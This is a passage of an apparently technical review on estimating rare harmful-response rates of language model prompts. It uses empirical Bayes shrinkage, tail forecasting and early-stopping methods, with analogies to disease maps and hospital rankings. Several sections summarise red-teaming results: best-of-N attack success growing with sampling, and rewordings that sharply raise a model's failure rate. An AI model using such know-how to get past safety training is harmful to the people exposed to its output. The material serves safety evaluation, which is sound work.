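| 54 | 66% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The rule can detect a threefold risk 74% of the time even when the average estimate is only 1.31, because most of the posterior distribution can lie above 1 when its mean is not far above 1. But a flag means only that the risk is probably above normal. The estimate is still too low, so a ward with three times the normal number of cases can look like one with a slight excess.

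The rule also produced false alarms, flagging between 3% and 10% of ordinary wards in the simulations with isolated wards. There were 527 ordinary wards and only five with raised risk, so a 6% rate would mean about 32 false alarms and at most five correct flags.

The rule did worst on isolated wards. At the original expected counts, it detected a threefold risk in 47% of them on average, compared with 95% in the cluster of four neighbours. In the smallest isolated ward, with 0.84 expected cases, it detected the risk 8% of the time, hardly more often than it flagged ordinary wards. Part of the difference is due to the small size of some isolated wards, but clusters in the table also did better at similar counts. This is because a ward in a cluster has neighbours with raised risk that help keep its estimate up, while an isolated ward's neighbours all pull its estimate down.

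With 20 clusters, the same threefold contrast was detected 56% of the time. The many cases in these clusters raised the county average, so the wards' risk relative to that average was only 2.1. Lowering the required probability from 80% to 70% helped in this setting. For a relative risk of 1.65 and four times the original counts, it raised detection from 71% to 82% and false alarms from 3% to 6%.

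Richardson and colleagues think it is mostly good that these models are conservative, because false alarms about disease have serious consequences. They acknowledge that most environmental risks are small and that the models are seriously underpowered to detect them. If someone already suspects a source, such as a factory, they recommend testing that place specifically instead of mapping the whole region.

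### Would a different prior have found it?

Richardson and colleagues also tried a version of the standard model with heavier tails, which allows sharper jumps between neighbouring wards. It performed about the same overall.

A mixture model made a larger difference. It sorts wards into a small number of risk classes, estimates how many classes there are, and favours putting neighbours in the same class. For the same isolated ward, its average estimates compare with the standard model's as follows:

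| Expected cases | True risk 2: standard → mixture | True risk 3: standard → mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 1.31 → 1.57 |
| 11 | 1.07 → 1.07 | 1.55 → 2.44 |
| 22 | 1.12 → 1.42 | 1.86 → 2.91 |
| 54 | 1.33 → 1.87 | 2.35 → 3.02 |

The mixture model moves a ward into a separate high-risk class when there is enough evidence for that class, and then estimates the size of the risk nearly correctly. Otherwise, it leaves the ward in the ordinary class and smooths its estimated risk at least as much as the standard model does. The two-group prior for failure rates behaved the same way.

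This all-or-nothing behaviour made it hard to choose a rule for flagging wards. For the isolated wards and the single cluster, Richardson and colleagues flagged any ward with more than a 5% probability of a risk above 1.5, which usually gave few false alarms. With 20 clusters, this rule flagged up to half of the ordinary wards, so they had to raise the required probability to 40%. An operator who doesn't know how many dangerous prompts there are, or whether they resemble one another, would have the same trouble choosing a rule.

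### Rankings without smoothing

In 2007, the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the George Eliot Hospital might have been the most dangerous in England in 2005/6, because it had 43% more deaths than expected. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) examined the underlying ranking of 152 trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Of the ten best and ten worst trusts, 13 had fewer than 65,000 admissions, although only 45% of all trusts were that small. None of the 27 largest trusts was in either group, which would happen in about one in 70 rankings if rank were unrelated to size.

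Small hospitals fill both ends of the ranking because rates based on fewer patients are noisier. If every hospital has a true death rate of 10%, one with 100 operations will usually have an observed rate between 4% and 16%, and one with 500 will usually be between 7.3% and 12.7%.

Tu and Gilthorpe also describe an expensive mistake of this kind, from an article by Howard Wainer. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation noticed that many of the best schools were small and gave about $1.7 billion to a project that converted large schools into small ones. Small schools were also overrepresented among the worst, and the project's results were disappointing.

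But luck doesn't explain everything in the hospital ranking. A 43% excess would fall within the usual range of chance only if the hospital expected about 20 deaths a year, and the George Eliot trust had more than 42,000 admissions. Unmeasured differences between patients may explain part of the excess, and so may poor care. Mid Staffordshire, where a public inquiry later found serious failures of care, was also in the bottom ten. The ranking also missed some large trusts whose excess was moderate but unlikely to be luck. Tu and Gilthorpe found that these trusts were above the upper 99% limit but not among the ten worst.

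Shrinkage corrects for the noise in such rankings. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* analyses data on 43,247 heart attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals, where raw death rates ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%. A hierarchical model narrowed the range to 6.3%–12.2%. The narrower range is probably closer to the truth for the hospitals as a group, but shrinkage makes truly bad hospitals harder to find. *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* (Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations of cancer care in Belgium in which a normal shrinkage model could be much less likely to detect centres with unusual death rates than methods that shrink less, especially when the centres were small.

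### From hospitals and wards to prompts

Prompts with little data may also be the riskiest ones, and the calibration check that George and colleagues used on hospitals would work for them too. In the earlier example, 100 prompts with two labelled responses each had a 20% failure rate, but their pooled estimates averaged 6.4%. Two responses are too few to check the estimate for a single prompt, but the operator could label two new responses to each prompt and count the failures across all 200. The pooled estimates predict about 13 failures and the operator would see about 40, which is enough to show that the estimates are too low.

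This check works only for groups the operator thinks to add up, such as prompts with few labels, in a rare language or on a new topic. A single dangerous prompt among harmless ones is more like an isolated ward, because the prompts most similar to it pull its estimate down. It also has less data. With eight draws and an average failure rate of 5%, the expected number of failures is 0.4, half that of the smallest isolated ward in the Yorkshire simulations. But a dangerous prompt can have a far higher relative risk than any of those wards did. If it fails 40% of the time and ordinary prompts fail 0.5% of the time, its relative risk is 80.

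It is also easier to get more data on a prompt than on a hospital or a ward. A hospital that treats five heart attacks a year can't treat a hundred more to settle its rating, but an operator can sample a hundred more responses to a suspicious prompt in minutes. About 5 of them will be failures, give or take 2, if the true failure rate is 5%, and about 15, give or take 4, if it is 15%. The operator still has to pay for labels, but the pooled estimate for a prompt doesn't have to be final, whereas the estimate for a small hospital often is.

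The fairness objection is weaker for prompts because, unlike hospitals, they have no reputation to damage. But pooling can still be unfair to users. Someone who asks an innocent question about poisons may get a refusal because of what other people's questions led to.

The most important difference is that some users of language models look for prompts that produce harmful responses. Nobody chooses a hospital in order to cause harm, and most heart attack patients go to larger hospitals, where death rates are lower. With language models, use can shift towards the prompts that fail most often. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, ten fail 40% of the time and the others 0.5%, an average of 0.54%. If people discover those ten and use them for 5% of all requests, the failure rate across requests rises to 2.5%, even though no prompt has become more likely to fail. A prior fitted before the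 discovery would still give such prompts a weight of one in a thousand.

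## Can a pooled model predict failures that have not yet been observed?

A pooled model can forecast how many prompts will fail as sampling continues. In one set of tests on harmful requests, forecasts from 100 draws per prompt were within two percentage points, on average, of the share of prompts that had failed after 1,000. But these forecasts don't show which prompts will fail, and they rely on an assumption about failure rates too low for the draws to measure.

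### What a clean test leaves open

If a prompt's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that such a result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 20 draws, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 draws with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3%.

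If a prompt fails once in 10,000 draws on average, a test of 100 draws will show no failures 99% of the time. But if users send the prompt 10,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. An operator would need about 30,000 draws without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than 0.01%.

Tests of that size are practical when a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated language models on families of school mathematics problems. Where a model had no failures in one million trials, the upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053%. This limit is 5.3/n rather than 3/n because it uses 99.5% confidence.

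*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends far fewer draws for safety tests. It found that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 draws per prompt, and it suggests stopping once they do. That may be enough for a prompt that fails often. But if 50 draws contain no failures, the estimate has been stable at zero throughout, and the true rate could still be 5.8%.

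A test with no failures can't show whether a prompt is able to fail. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, exact confidence intervals often have a lower limit of zero. An operator then can't distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 draws.

Pooling tests that found no failures lowers the upper limit on the average failure rate across prompts, but not the limit for the worst prompt. If 1,000 prompts each have 100 sampled responses and none fail, the average failure rate is below 0.003% with 95% confidence. One prompt could still fail 3% of the time if the other 999 never fail.

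Such hidden failures seem to be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. They compared the results with a single greedy response, which a model produces by always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of one):

| Language model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
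|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### From 100 draws to 1,000

Ten thousand draws per prompt are too many for most tests, so it would help to forecast the right-hand column from a smaller sample. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SABER. Each draw is a complete attempt to obtain a harmful response, including the judge's verdict. SABER fits the beta-binomial model, with its parameters a and b (α and β in the paper), to the failure counts by maximum likelihood.

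Averaging (1 − p)^N over the beta distribution gives the expected share of prompts without a failure in N draws. For large N, it is approximately

Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) · N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The exponent depends only on a because the prompts that survive N draws are mostly those that fail less than about once in N. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to p^(a−1), so the share of prompts with a failure rate below 1/N is proportional to N^(−a).

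The value of a therefore determines how quickly risk grows with further sampling. In 12 combinations of attack method, language model and judge, the fitted values ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Drawing ten times as many responses would leave 71% of the clean prompts clean at 0.15, but only 4% at 1.44. The failure rate on the first draw is a poor guide to this growth. One attack method against GPT-4.1 mini succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

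The version of SABER that usually worked best predicts the share of prompts with no failure in N draws by multiplying the share with no failure in n draws by (n/N)^a. Suppose a is 0.37 and, after 100 draws, 119 of 159 prompts have failed at least once and 40 have not. After 1,000 draws, about 40 × (100/1,000)^0.37 = 17 prompts should still have no failures. The other 142, or 89%, should have failed at least once.

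Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true figures. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that put each request's observed failure rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N had an error of 12.04 points. This baseline assumes that a request with no failures in the 100 attempts will never fail.

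SABER's largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true share was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues also observe that the method underestimates more often than it overestimates, and underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### Failure rates below the reach of the data

The forecast depends most on a, which describes the prior near zero, where the data are thinnest. With 100 draws per prompt, failure rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and zero all usually produce no failures. The estimate of a therefore comes largely from prompts that fail more often, and it relies on the assumption that the same curve continues down to zero.

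In the example with 40 clean prompts, SABER forecasts that 23 of them will fail at least once by 1,000 draws and 33 by 10,000. If each prompt instead had a failure rate of 0.01%, only about 4 would fail by 1,000 draws and 25 by 10,000. If none of them could fail, both numbers would be zero. It is hard to tell a 0.01% failure rate from a zero rate using the first 100 draws per prompt, because 40 prompts with a 0.01% rate would show no failures 67% of the time.

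A beta distribution doesn't allow for prompts that can never fail, so the forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. Some prompts may be safe, for example because a filter blocks every harmful answer. Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a share π of prompts has a failure rate of exactly zero, and the forecast levels off at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate from a small test, because a prompt that never fails looks the same as one that fails very rarely.

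Feng and colleagues also tested whether the beta distribution fitted their counts. It passed in nine of the 12 settings, was marginal in one and failed in two. Those three settings had borderline results or too many prompts that almost never or almost always failed. SABER's forecasts for 1,000 draws were still fairly accurate there, but an operator who used the same fit to forecast a million draws would depend much more on the part of the curve that the test couldn't check.

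More prompts can improve the estimate of a even if each gets fewer draws. In a simulation with 10,000 draws in total, the estimate was most precise with about ten draws on each of 1,000 prompts. This design is good for forecasting the total but tells us little about any single prompt, since ten draws without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 26%.

### The same risk for every clean prompt

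Even an accurate forecast for the whole set doesn't show which prompts will fail. With the prior from one of Feng and colleagues' fits (a = 0.37, b = 2.14), a prompt with no failures in 100 draws has an estimated failure rate of 0.36% and a 57% chance of at least one failure in the next 900 draws. Both numbers are the same for all 40 clean prompts, because the model uses only their counts.

To separate them, the operator needs other information, such as the text of the prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) uses a regression to predict, for each prompt, a lower bound on the number of responses the model will generate before its first unsafe one. It then calibrates the bound to make it reliable. This could help an operator limit how often a system answers a prompt. But if the bound is right for 90% of prompts, the dangerous ones could all be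 among the other 10%.

An operator with access to the model's weights can also measure rare failures on a single prompt with far fewer draws. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful responses more often. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce a harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless responses count as zero, and the average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate.

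With 500 draws, this method can estimate failure rates around 0.01%. At that rate, 500 ordinary draws would contain no failures 95% of the time. On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted draws generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method shares very little information across requests. Angell and colleagues use a tenth of them to choose the altered model, then estimate each request's failure rate from its own draws. The estimate can still be too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered model almost never does.

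### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

SABER forecasts what happens when an operator draws more responses to the same prompts. A live system also receives new prompts, and the most dangerous of a million prompts may be far worse than the most dangerous of a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this worst case with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

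The method models the upper tail of the failure rates instead of fitting a curve to all the prompts. It converts each prompt's failure rate p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of this plot is close to a straight line, so the method fits a line to the ten points and extends it to rarer, higher-scoring prompts.

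Suppose 1,000 test prompts give the first two rows of this table, and the line continues through the next two:

| Share of prompts with a higher failure rate | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 11% |

Every prompt in the test fails less than 1% of the time, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about 11% of the time.

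The method needs failure rates for prompts that would show no failures in an ordinary test. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so this probability takes a single calculation and is almost never zero. But the same harmful information can appear in many wordings, so the probability of one text understates the true failure rate.

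Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The tail method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a normal distribution fitted to the scores of all the prompts. The tail method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, and the normal fit did so 72% of the time. Despite the large average error, 72% of the tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

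The difference was larger for predictions of the share of prompts that would exceed a given danger threshold when few or none of the test prompts did. The tail method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the normal fit. The normal fit depends mostly on the bulk of the prompts, just as the beta prior that hid the dangerous prompts in the earlier example depended on the ordinary ones. The tail method avoids this by using only the ten highest scores, but with so few points, its line can change a lot from one test set to another.

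In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated failure rates from 100 to 500 sampled responses per prompt. Their forecasts of the highest failure rate were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 50%.

### Stopping a test early

A forecast made during a test could also help decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that uses a hierarchical model to make this decision. In the model, the log-odds of success on each prompt come from a common normal distribution, as the hospital effects did in Medicare's model. In the main experiment, optstop stops testing a group of prompts when the 97% interval for the group's average is less than 5 percentage points wide, or when further trials have almost stopped narrowing it. It can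 also stop sampling individual prompts earlier.

That experiment covered nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each had about 200 prompts with ten trials per prompt. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The average scores changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

These results support early stopping for measuring an average, but they don't show that it is safe when a single prompt matters. In the setting with the largest reduction in trials, optstop stopped after 54, so at least 146 of the 200 prompts had no trials, and a dangerous prompt among them would have gone unnoticed.

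A low success rate can make the interval narrow before any success has occurred, which is a problem if success means completing a dangerous task. The optstop software guards against this by multiplying the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit when measured performance falls below 1%. The real interval must then be less than 1 point wide instead of 5.

The main experiment never triggered this rule, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. The evidence comes from a separate test on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%:

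| | Trials before stopping | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 120 | 2.7% |
| Interval widened fivefold | 910 | 0.8% |

The safeguard clearly helped, but in this test it was set to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. If optstop compares the early estimate of 2.7% with the threshold, the default setting would have left the safeguard off in this test, where it was needed.

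The model behind optstop also cannot represent very rare failures on single prompts. For numerical stability, it keeps every prompt's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it treats a prompt that fails once in 10,000 draws as one that fails at least once in 400. According to the paper, intervals near 0% or 100% may also contain the true value less often than their stated rate.

### When the mix of prompts changes

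SABER's parameters a and b describe a particular set of prompts, and Feng and colleagues warn that both may change if the set does. Jones and colleagues similarly assume in their forecasts that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption would fail if a chatbot's first users were programmers and it later attracted teenagers, even if the language model stayed the same.

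In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the effect in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and later use contained the other kinds, the squared error of the extreme-value forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

A forecast can fail even if the mix of prompts doesn't change. In the main version of the game, 0.32% of prompts were of an especially risky kind. A test of 44 prompts includes none of these 87% of the time, while a later set of 891 includes at least one 94% of the time. When the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, so a line fitted to those scores contains no information about the risky ones.

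The same problem seems to occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast was too low for all 11 language models they tested, whereas the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that noise in the ten highest scores tends to raise the forecast, while missing kinds of prompt and some tail shapes lower it. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the prompts.

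They argue that no forecaster can predict failures on rare prompts if scores on common prompts carry little information about them. Instead, they train the language model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But the training needs examples of the prompts that will arrive later, so it wouldn't help with a kind of request that nobody has thought of.

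### When users search for failures

Users who look for prompts that are likely to fail deliberately change the mix of requests. This can raise the failure rate across requests without making any prompt more likely to fail, as in the example of the ten discovered prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adjust their prompts to the model's answers, and they name this as a question for later work.

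Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's failure rate. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to get round the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. An operator who tested only the original would have had almost no chance of seeing a failure.

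They also used failure rates from some of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so nearly every question probably had rewordings in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting failures on new questions.

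### When the judge is wrong

All these methods count what a judge labels as a failure, and estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly labels one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, a prompt that never produces a harmful response has a 63% chance of at least one apparent failure in 10,000 draws. A false-alarm rate of about one in 32,000 would be enough to produce Phi-4's 27.1% in the table of harmful requests, even if the model never gave a harmful response. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. An operator can check for false alarms by having people read the few responses the judge flagged on otherwise clean prompts.

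SABER's forecasts also depend on the judge. For one attack method against Llama 3.1 8B, one judge flagged a failure on 97.6% of requests within 1,000 draws, and another flagged one on 88.0%. The fitted values of a were 0.81 and 0.54, respectively. SABER predicted both rates to within about one percentage point, but that accuracy doesn't show which judge was right.

Missed failures are harder to detect. If a judge misses half of all harmful responses at random, every measured failure rate is half the true rate, and the operator can correct for this after checking a sample of labels. But if the judge never flags a particular kind of harm, such as dangerous advice in a language it handles poorly, those failures don't appear in the counts. SABER would then forecast the judge's future verdicts correctly while missing every failure of that kind.

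## Which methods pool data but still flag outlying prompts?

Operators can pool data and still flag dangerous prompts if they use a prior that allows for rare, extreme failure rates and decide based on each prompt's probability of being dangerous. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts with eight labelled responses each, ten prompts fail 40% of the time and the rest fail 0.5% of the time. With a prior that includes a separate dangerous group, this decision rule finds about nine of the ten and raises about seven false alarms. With a single beta prior, the same rule finds about two. Other methods change the value that estimates shrink toward, limit how far an estimate can move, or collect more data on doubtful prompts.

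### Choosing the target

Suppose the operator can pick out a class of 100 requests about poisons that contains all ten dangerous prompts. For a prompt with two failures in eight, a beta prior that matches this class gives an estimated failure rate of 21%, compared with 5% for one that matches all 10,000 prompts. With the correct two-group prior, using the class instead of all the prompts raises the probability that the prompt is dangerous from 24% to 97%.

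A badly drawn class has the opposite effect. If a dangerous prompt is worded like a cooking question, it may end up in a class where only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Two failures would then raise its probability of being dangerous to only 3%, so the operator would probably not investigate it.

Very small classes are also a problem, because their priors depend heavily on which prompts they happen to contain. Even if 10% of such prompts are dangerous, a class of 15 contains no dangerous prompt 21% of the time. Nested categories help because the priors for small classes then draw more on data from wider ones. Regions of similar embeddings have the same trade-off, since the prompts in a narrower region are more alike but there are fewer of them.

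The data can sometimes supply the shrinkage targets. *Generalized Empirical Bayes Modeling via Frequentist Goodness of Fit* re-analyses 70 tumour rates in rats. The standard beta prior shrinks every rate towards the overall mean of about 14%. The more flexible prior has peaks at 3.4% and 15.6% and shrinks the rates towards those instead, without anyone having to sort the rats into classes first.

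### Priors that leave room for outliers

How far an extreme estimate moves depends on the tail of the prior. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, use a formula that shows why. If f is the density of the observed averages across prompts, and the noise is normal with variance σ², the posterior mean is

estimate = y + σ² · f′(y)/f(y)

The second term is the shift. It is large where f falls steeply relative to its height. With σ² = 1 and a common mean of zero, the shift towards the mean is:

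| How f falls far from the mean | Shift at y = 3 | Shift at y = 6 | Shift at y = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a normal curve with variance 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Like e^(−y) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Like 1/y² | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A normal prior gives the first row, so the estimates for the most unusual prompts move the most. A heavy-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, gives the last row and barely moves them. A prior with tails like 1/y² would move Simon and Simon's measurement of 6 only to about 5.7, whereas the James–Stein estimator moved it to about 1.6.

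The heavy tail has to be in the prior. If the operator assumes heavy-tailed noise instead, an extreme average looks more like sampling error. Koenker and Gu show that models with heavy-tailed noise shrink extreme values more than a model with normal noise does.

Heavy tails also can't make up for weak data, and they made little difference on the disease maps of Richardson and colleagues.

A mixture prior like the two-group prior describes a few groups explicitly, whereas in a nonparametric prior the data determine the number and position of the groups. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Biomarker Imputation and Estimation* (Barbehenn and Zhao, 2023) explains how to fit one. The operator lists candidate values, which for failure rates could be every half percentage point from 0% to 100%. A computer then finds the weights on those values that make the observed data most likely. With the candidates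 fixed, the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at an answer that is only locally best.

Koenker and Gu compared the nonparametric prior with linear shrinkage in simulations where the noise had variance 1. When half the true values were −2 and half were 2, with 1,000 units, the average squared error was 0.80 for the best linear shrinkage and 0.28 for the nonparametric prior. When the true values were normally distributed, which makes linear shrinkage ideal, the nonparametric prior had slightly more error with 1,000 units (0.51 compared with 0.50) and a larger disadvantage with 100 units (0.57 compared with 0.50).

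The counts themselves can show that a single beta prior is wrong. For the 10,000 prompts, the true two-group distribution and the beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation predict:

| Failures in 8 draws | Prompts expected from the two groups | Prompts expected from the beta prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,597 | 9,615 |
| 1 | 387 | 345 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 0.5 |

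The beta prior predicts four times too many prompts with two failures and far too few with four or more. Comparing its predictions with the observed counts requires no new labels. But with only 1,000 prompts, the operator would expect one dangerous prompt, and the mismatch would be hard to tell from chance.

Flexible priors still rely on assumptions about the noise. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (Banerjee, Fu and colleagues, 2020) allows the noise level to differ between units and to be related to the true value. Many other methods rule out that relation. But the paper's model assumes that the number of observations is unrelated to the true value, which is false if a system samples suspicious prompts more often. The paper also mainly uses a loss that tolerates larger errors for noisier units. That suits mutual fund returns, one of its applications, but an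 operator may care most about a prompt with erratic scores.

### A limit on how far an estimate can move

In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed a compromise called limited translation. Each estimate moves towards the common mean by the usual amount, w|y − μ|, or by a fixed limit L, whichever is smaller. For a prompt far from the mean, the estimate is the prompt's own average minus L if that average is high, or plus L if it is low. The estimate then has variance σ² and a bias of size L, so its expected squared error levels off at σ² + L², however unusual the prompt is.

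Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, calculate what this protection costs if the normal prior is right. Let c be the distance at which the limit takes effect, measured in standard deviations of the observed averages. For a single score per prompt, their formula for the lost share of the average gain simplifies to

2[(1 + c²)Q(c) − cφ(c)]

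where φ is the standard normal density and Q(c) is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds c. In the running normal example, σ² and τ² are both 0.25. The last column below is for a prompt whose true mean is 2.0 above the common mean, if the operator checks every prompt with an estimate more than 1.5 above it:

| Limit takes effect at (c) | Furthest an estimate can move (L) | Share of average gain kept | Highest expected squared error | Chance of checking the outlying prompt |
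|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 58% | 0.28 | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 85% | 0.38 | 62% |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 95% | 0.53 | 48% |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 99% | 0.75 | 34% |
| No limit | Unlimited | 100% | Unlimited | 2% |

At c = 1, the operator keeps 85% of the gain and is about 27 times as likely to check the outlying prompt as with full pooling. The operator would need to check about 4 prompts in 1,000, compared with 17 when using each prompt's own average.

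Efron and Morris tried the limit on their 18 baseball players. A version designed to keep 80% of the gain let each estimate move by at most 0.68 standard errors. It reduced the highest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52. Roberto Clemente's predicted average rose from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he achieved. The total squared error rose from 5.01 with full shrinkage to about 5.8, a third of the error without pooling. A slightly looser limit, designed to keep 90% of the gain, lowered the total to about 4.5, less than with full shrinkage.

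But the largest single error, for Thurman Munson, got worse. He batted .178 at first and .316 afterwards. His early average was mostly bad luck, and full shrinkage corrected more of it than the limited version did. Limiting how far estimates can move protects a truly unusual prompt, but it also leaves more error in the estimate for an ordinary prompt with unlucky draws.

Failure rates show the same trade-off. Efron and Morris first transformed the batting averages so that the noise was about the same for every player. With their transformation and the 0.68 limit, a prompt with two failures in eight gets an estimate of at least about 15%, whereas the beta prior gave 5%. However, the 387 prompts with one failure each get an estimate of at least about 6%, although nearly all of them fail only 0.5% of the time. With eight draws, the transformation also equalizes the noise only roughly.

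Koenker and Gu connect these limits to Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 idea of minimising the average error while keeping every unit's expected error below a ceiling. This is equivalent to setting aside a share ε of the prior for unknown values and assuming the worst about them. In the example with true values of −2 and 2, the two-point prior alone puts no limit on the error for a unit far from both. Setting aside 20% of the prior lowers the worst expected error to about 1.67 but raises the average error from 0.27 to 0.41. Setting aside 5% raises the average only to 0.31, but the worst expected error is higher than with 20%.

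Duan and Wang apply a similar limit when the target may be wrong. Their method estimates the targets, which can be cluster centres, together with the individual values. With a single common target, each estimate stays within λ of the unit's own average. A few extreme units also can't move the target far. With high probability, the largest error for an outlying unit is at most a constant times √(log m / n), where m is the number of units and n the number of draws. This is the same order as the largest error without pooling.

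The guarantee is weak at the sample sizes that matter here. With 1,000 prompts, four draws per prompt and a variance of 1 per draw, the theorem uses a λ of at least 12.7. The method gives every prompt within λ of the target exactly the target value, so it would pool all the prompts completely in the normal example. To avoid this, an operator would have to choose a much smaller λ and lose the theorem's guarantee.

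### Restoring the spread

Pooled estimates are too close together, so they understate how many prompts lie above a threshold. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* describes a correction that Thomas Louis published in 1984, called constrained Bayes. It requires the estimates to have the same mean and variance as the true values, then minimises the squared error under that requirement. The solution multiplies each estimate's distance from the mean by

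√(1 + average posterior variance / variance of the estimates)

In the normal model, a prompt's own average then gets a weight of about √(1 − w) instead of 1 − w. With w = 0.5, a prompt observed 2.0 above the common mean is estimated to be 1.41 above it instead of 1.0, and the average squared error rises from 0.125 to 0.146.

This correction raises the number of prompts estimated to be above 1.0 from 2 to 23 per 1,000, which matches the true number. But only about a third of those 23 would truly be above 1.0. The correction stretches all the estimates by the same factor, so it adds no information about which prompts are dangerous. It can also fit badly when the true values are very skewed, as failure rates probably are.

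Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, aim for good ranks and a good overall distribution as well as reasonable individual estimates. Their method works in three steps:

1. Average the posterior distributions of all the prompts to estimate the overall distribution of true values.
2. Rank the prompts by their expected rank, which is the sum of the probabilities that a prompt's value is at least as high as each other prompt's.
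3. Give each prompt the value at its rank in the estimated distribution.

With the correct two-group prior, the estimated distribution for the 10,000 prompts would have about ten values of 40%. The roughly seven prompts with three or more failures would each get one. The other three values would have to go to prompts with two failures, but there are nine of those with identical data, so three would get 40% and six would get 0.5%. These estimates would describe the whole set well, but they would be poor estimates for those nine prompts, which all have the same 24% chance of being dangerous.

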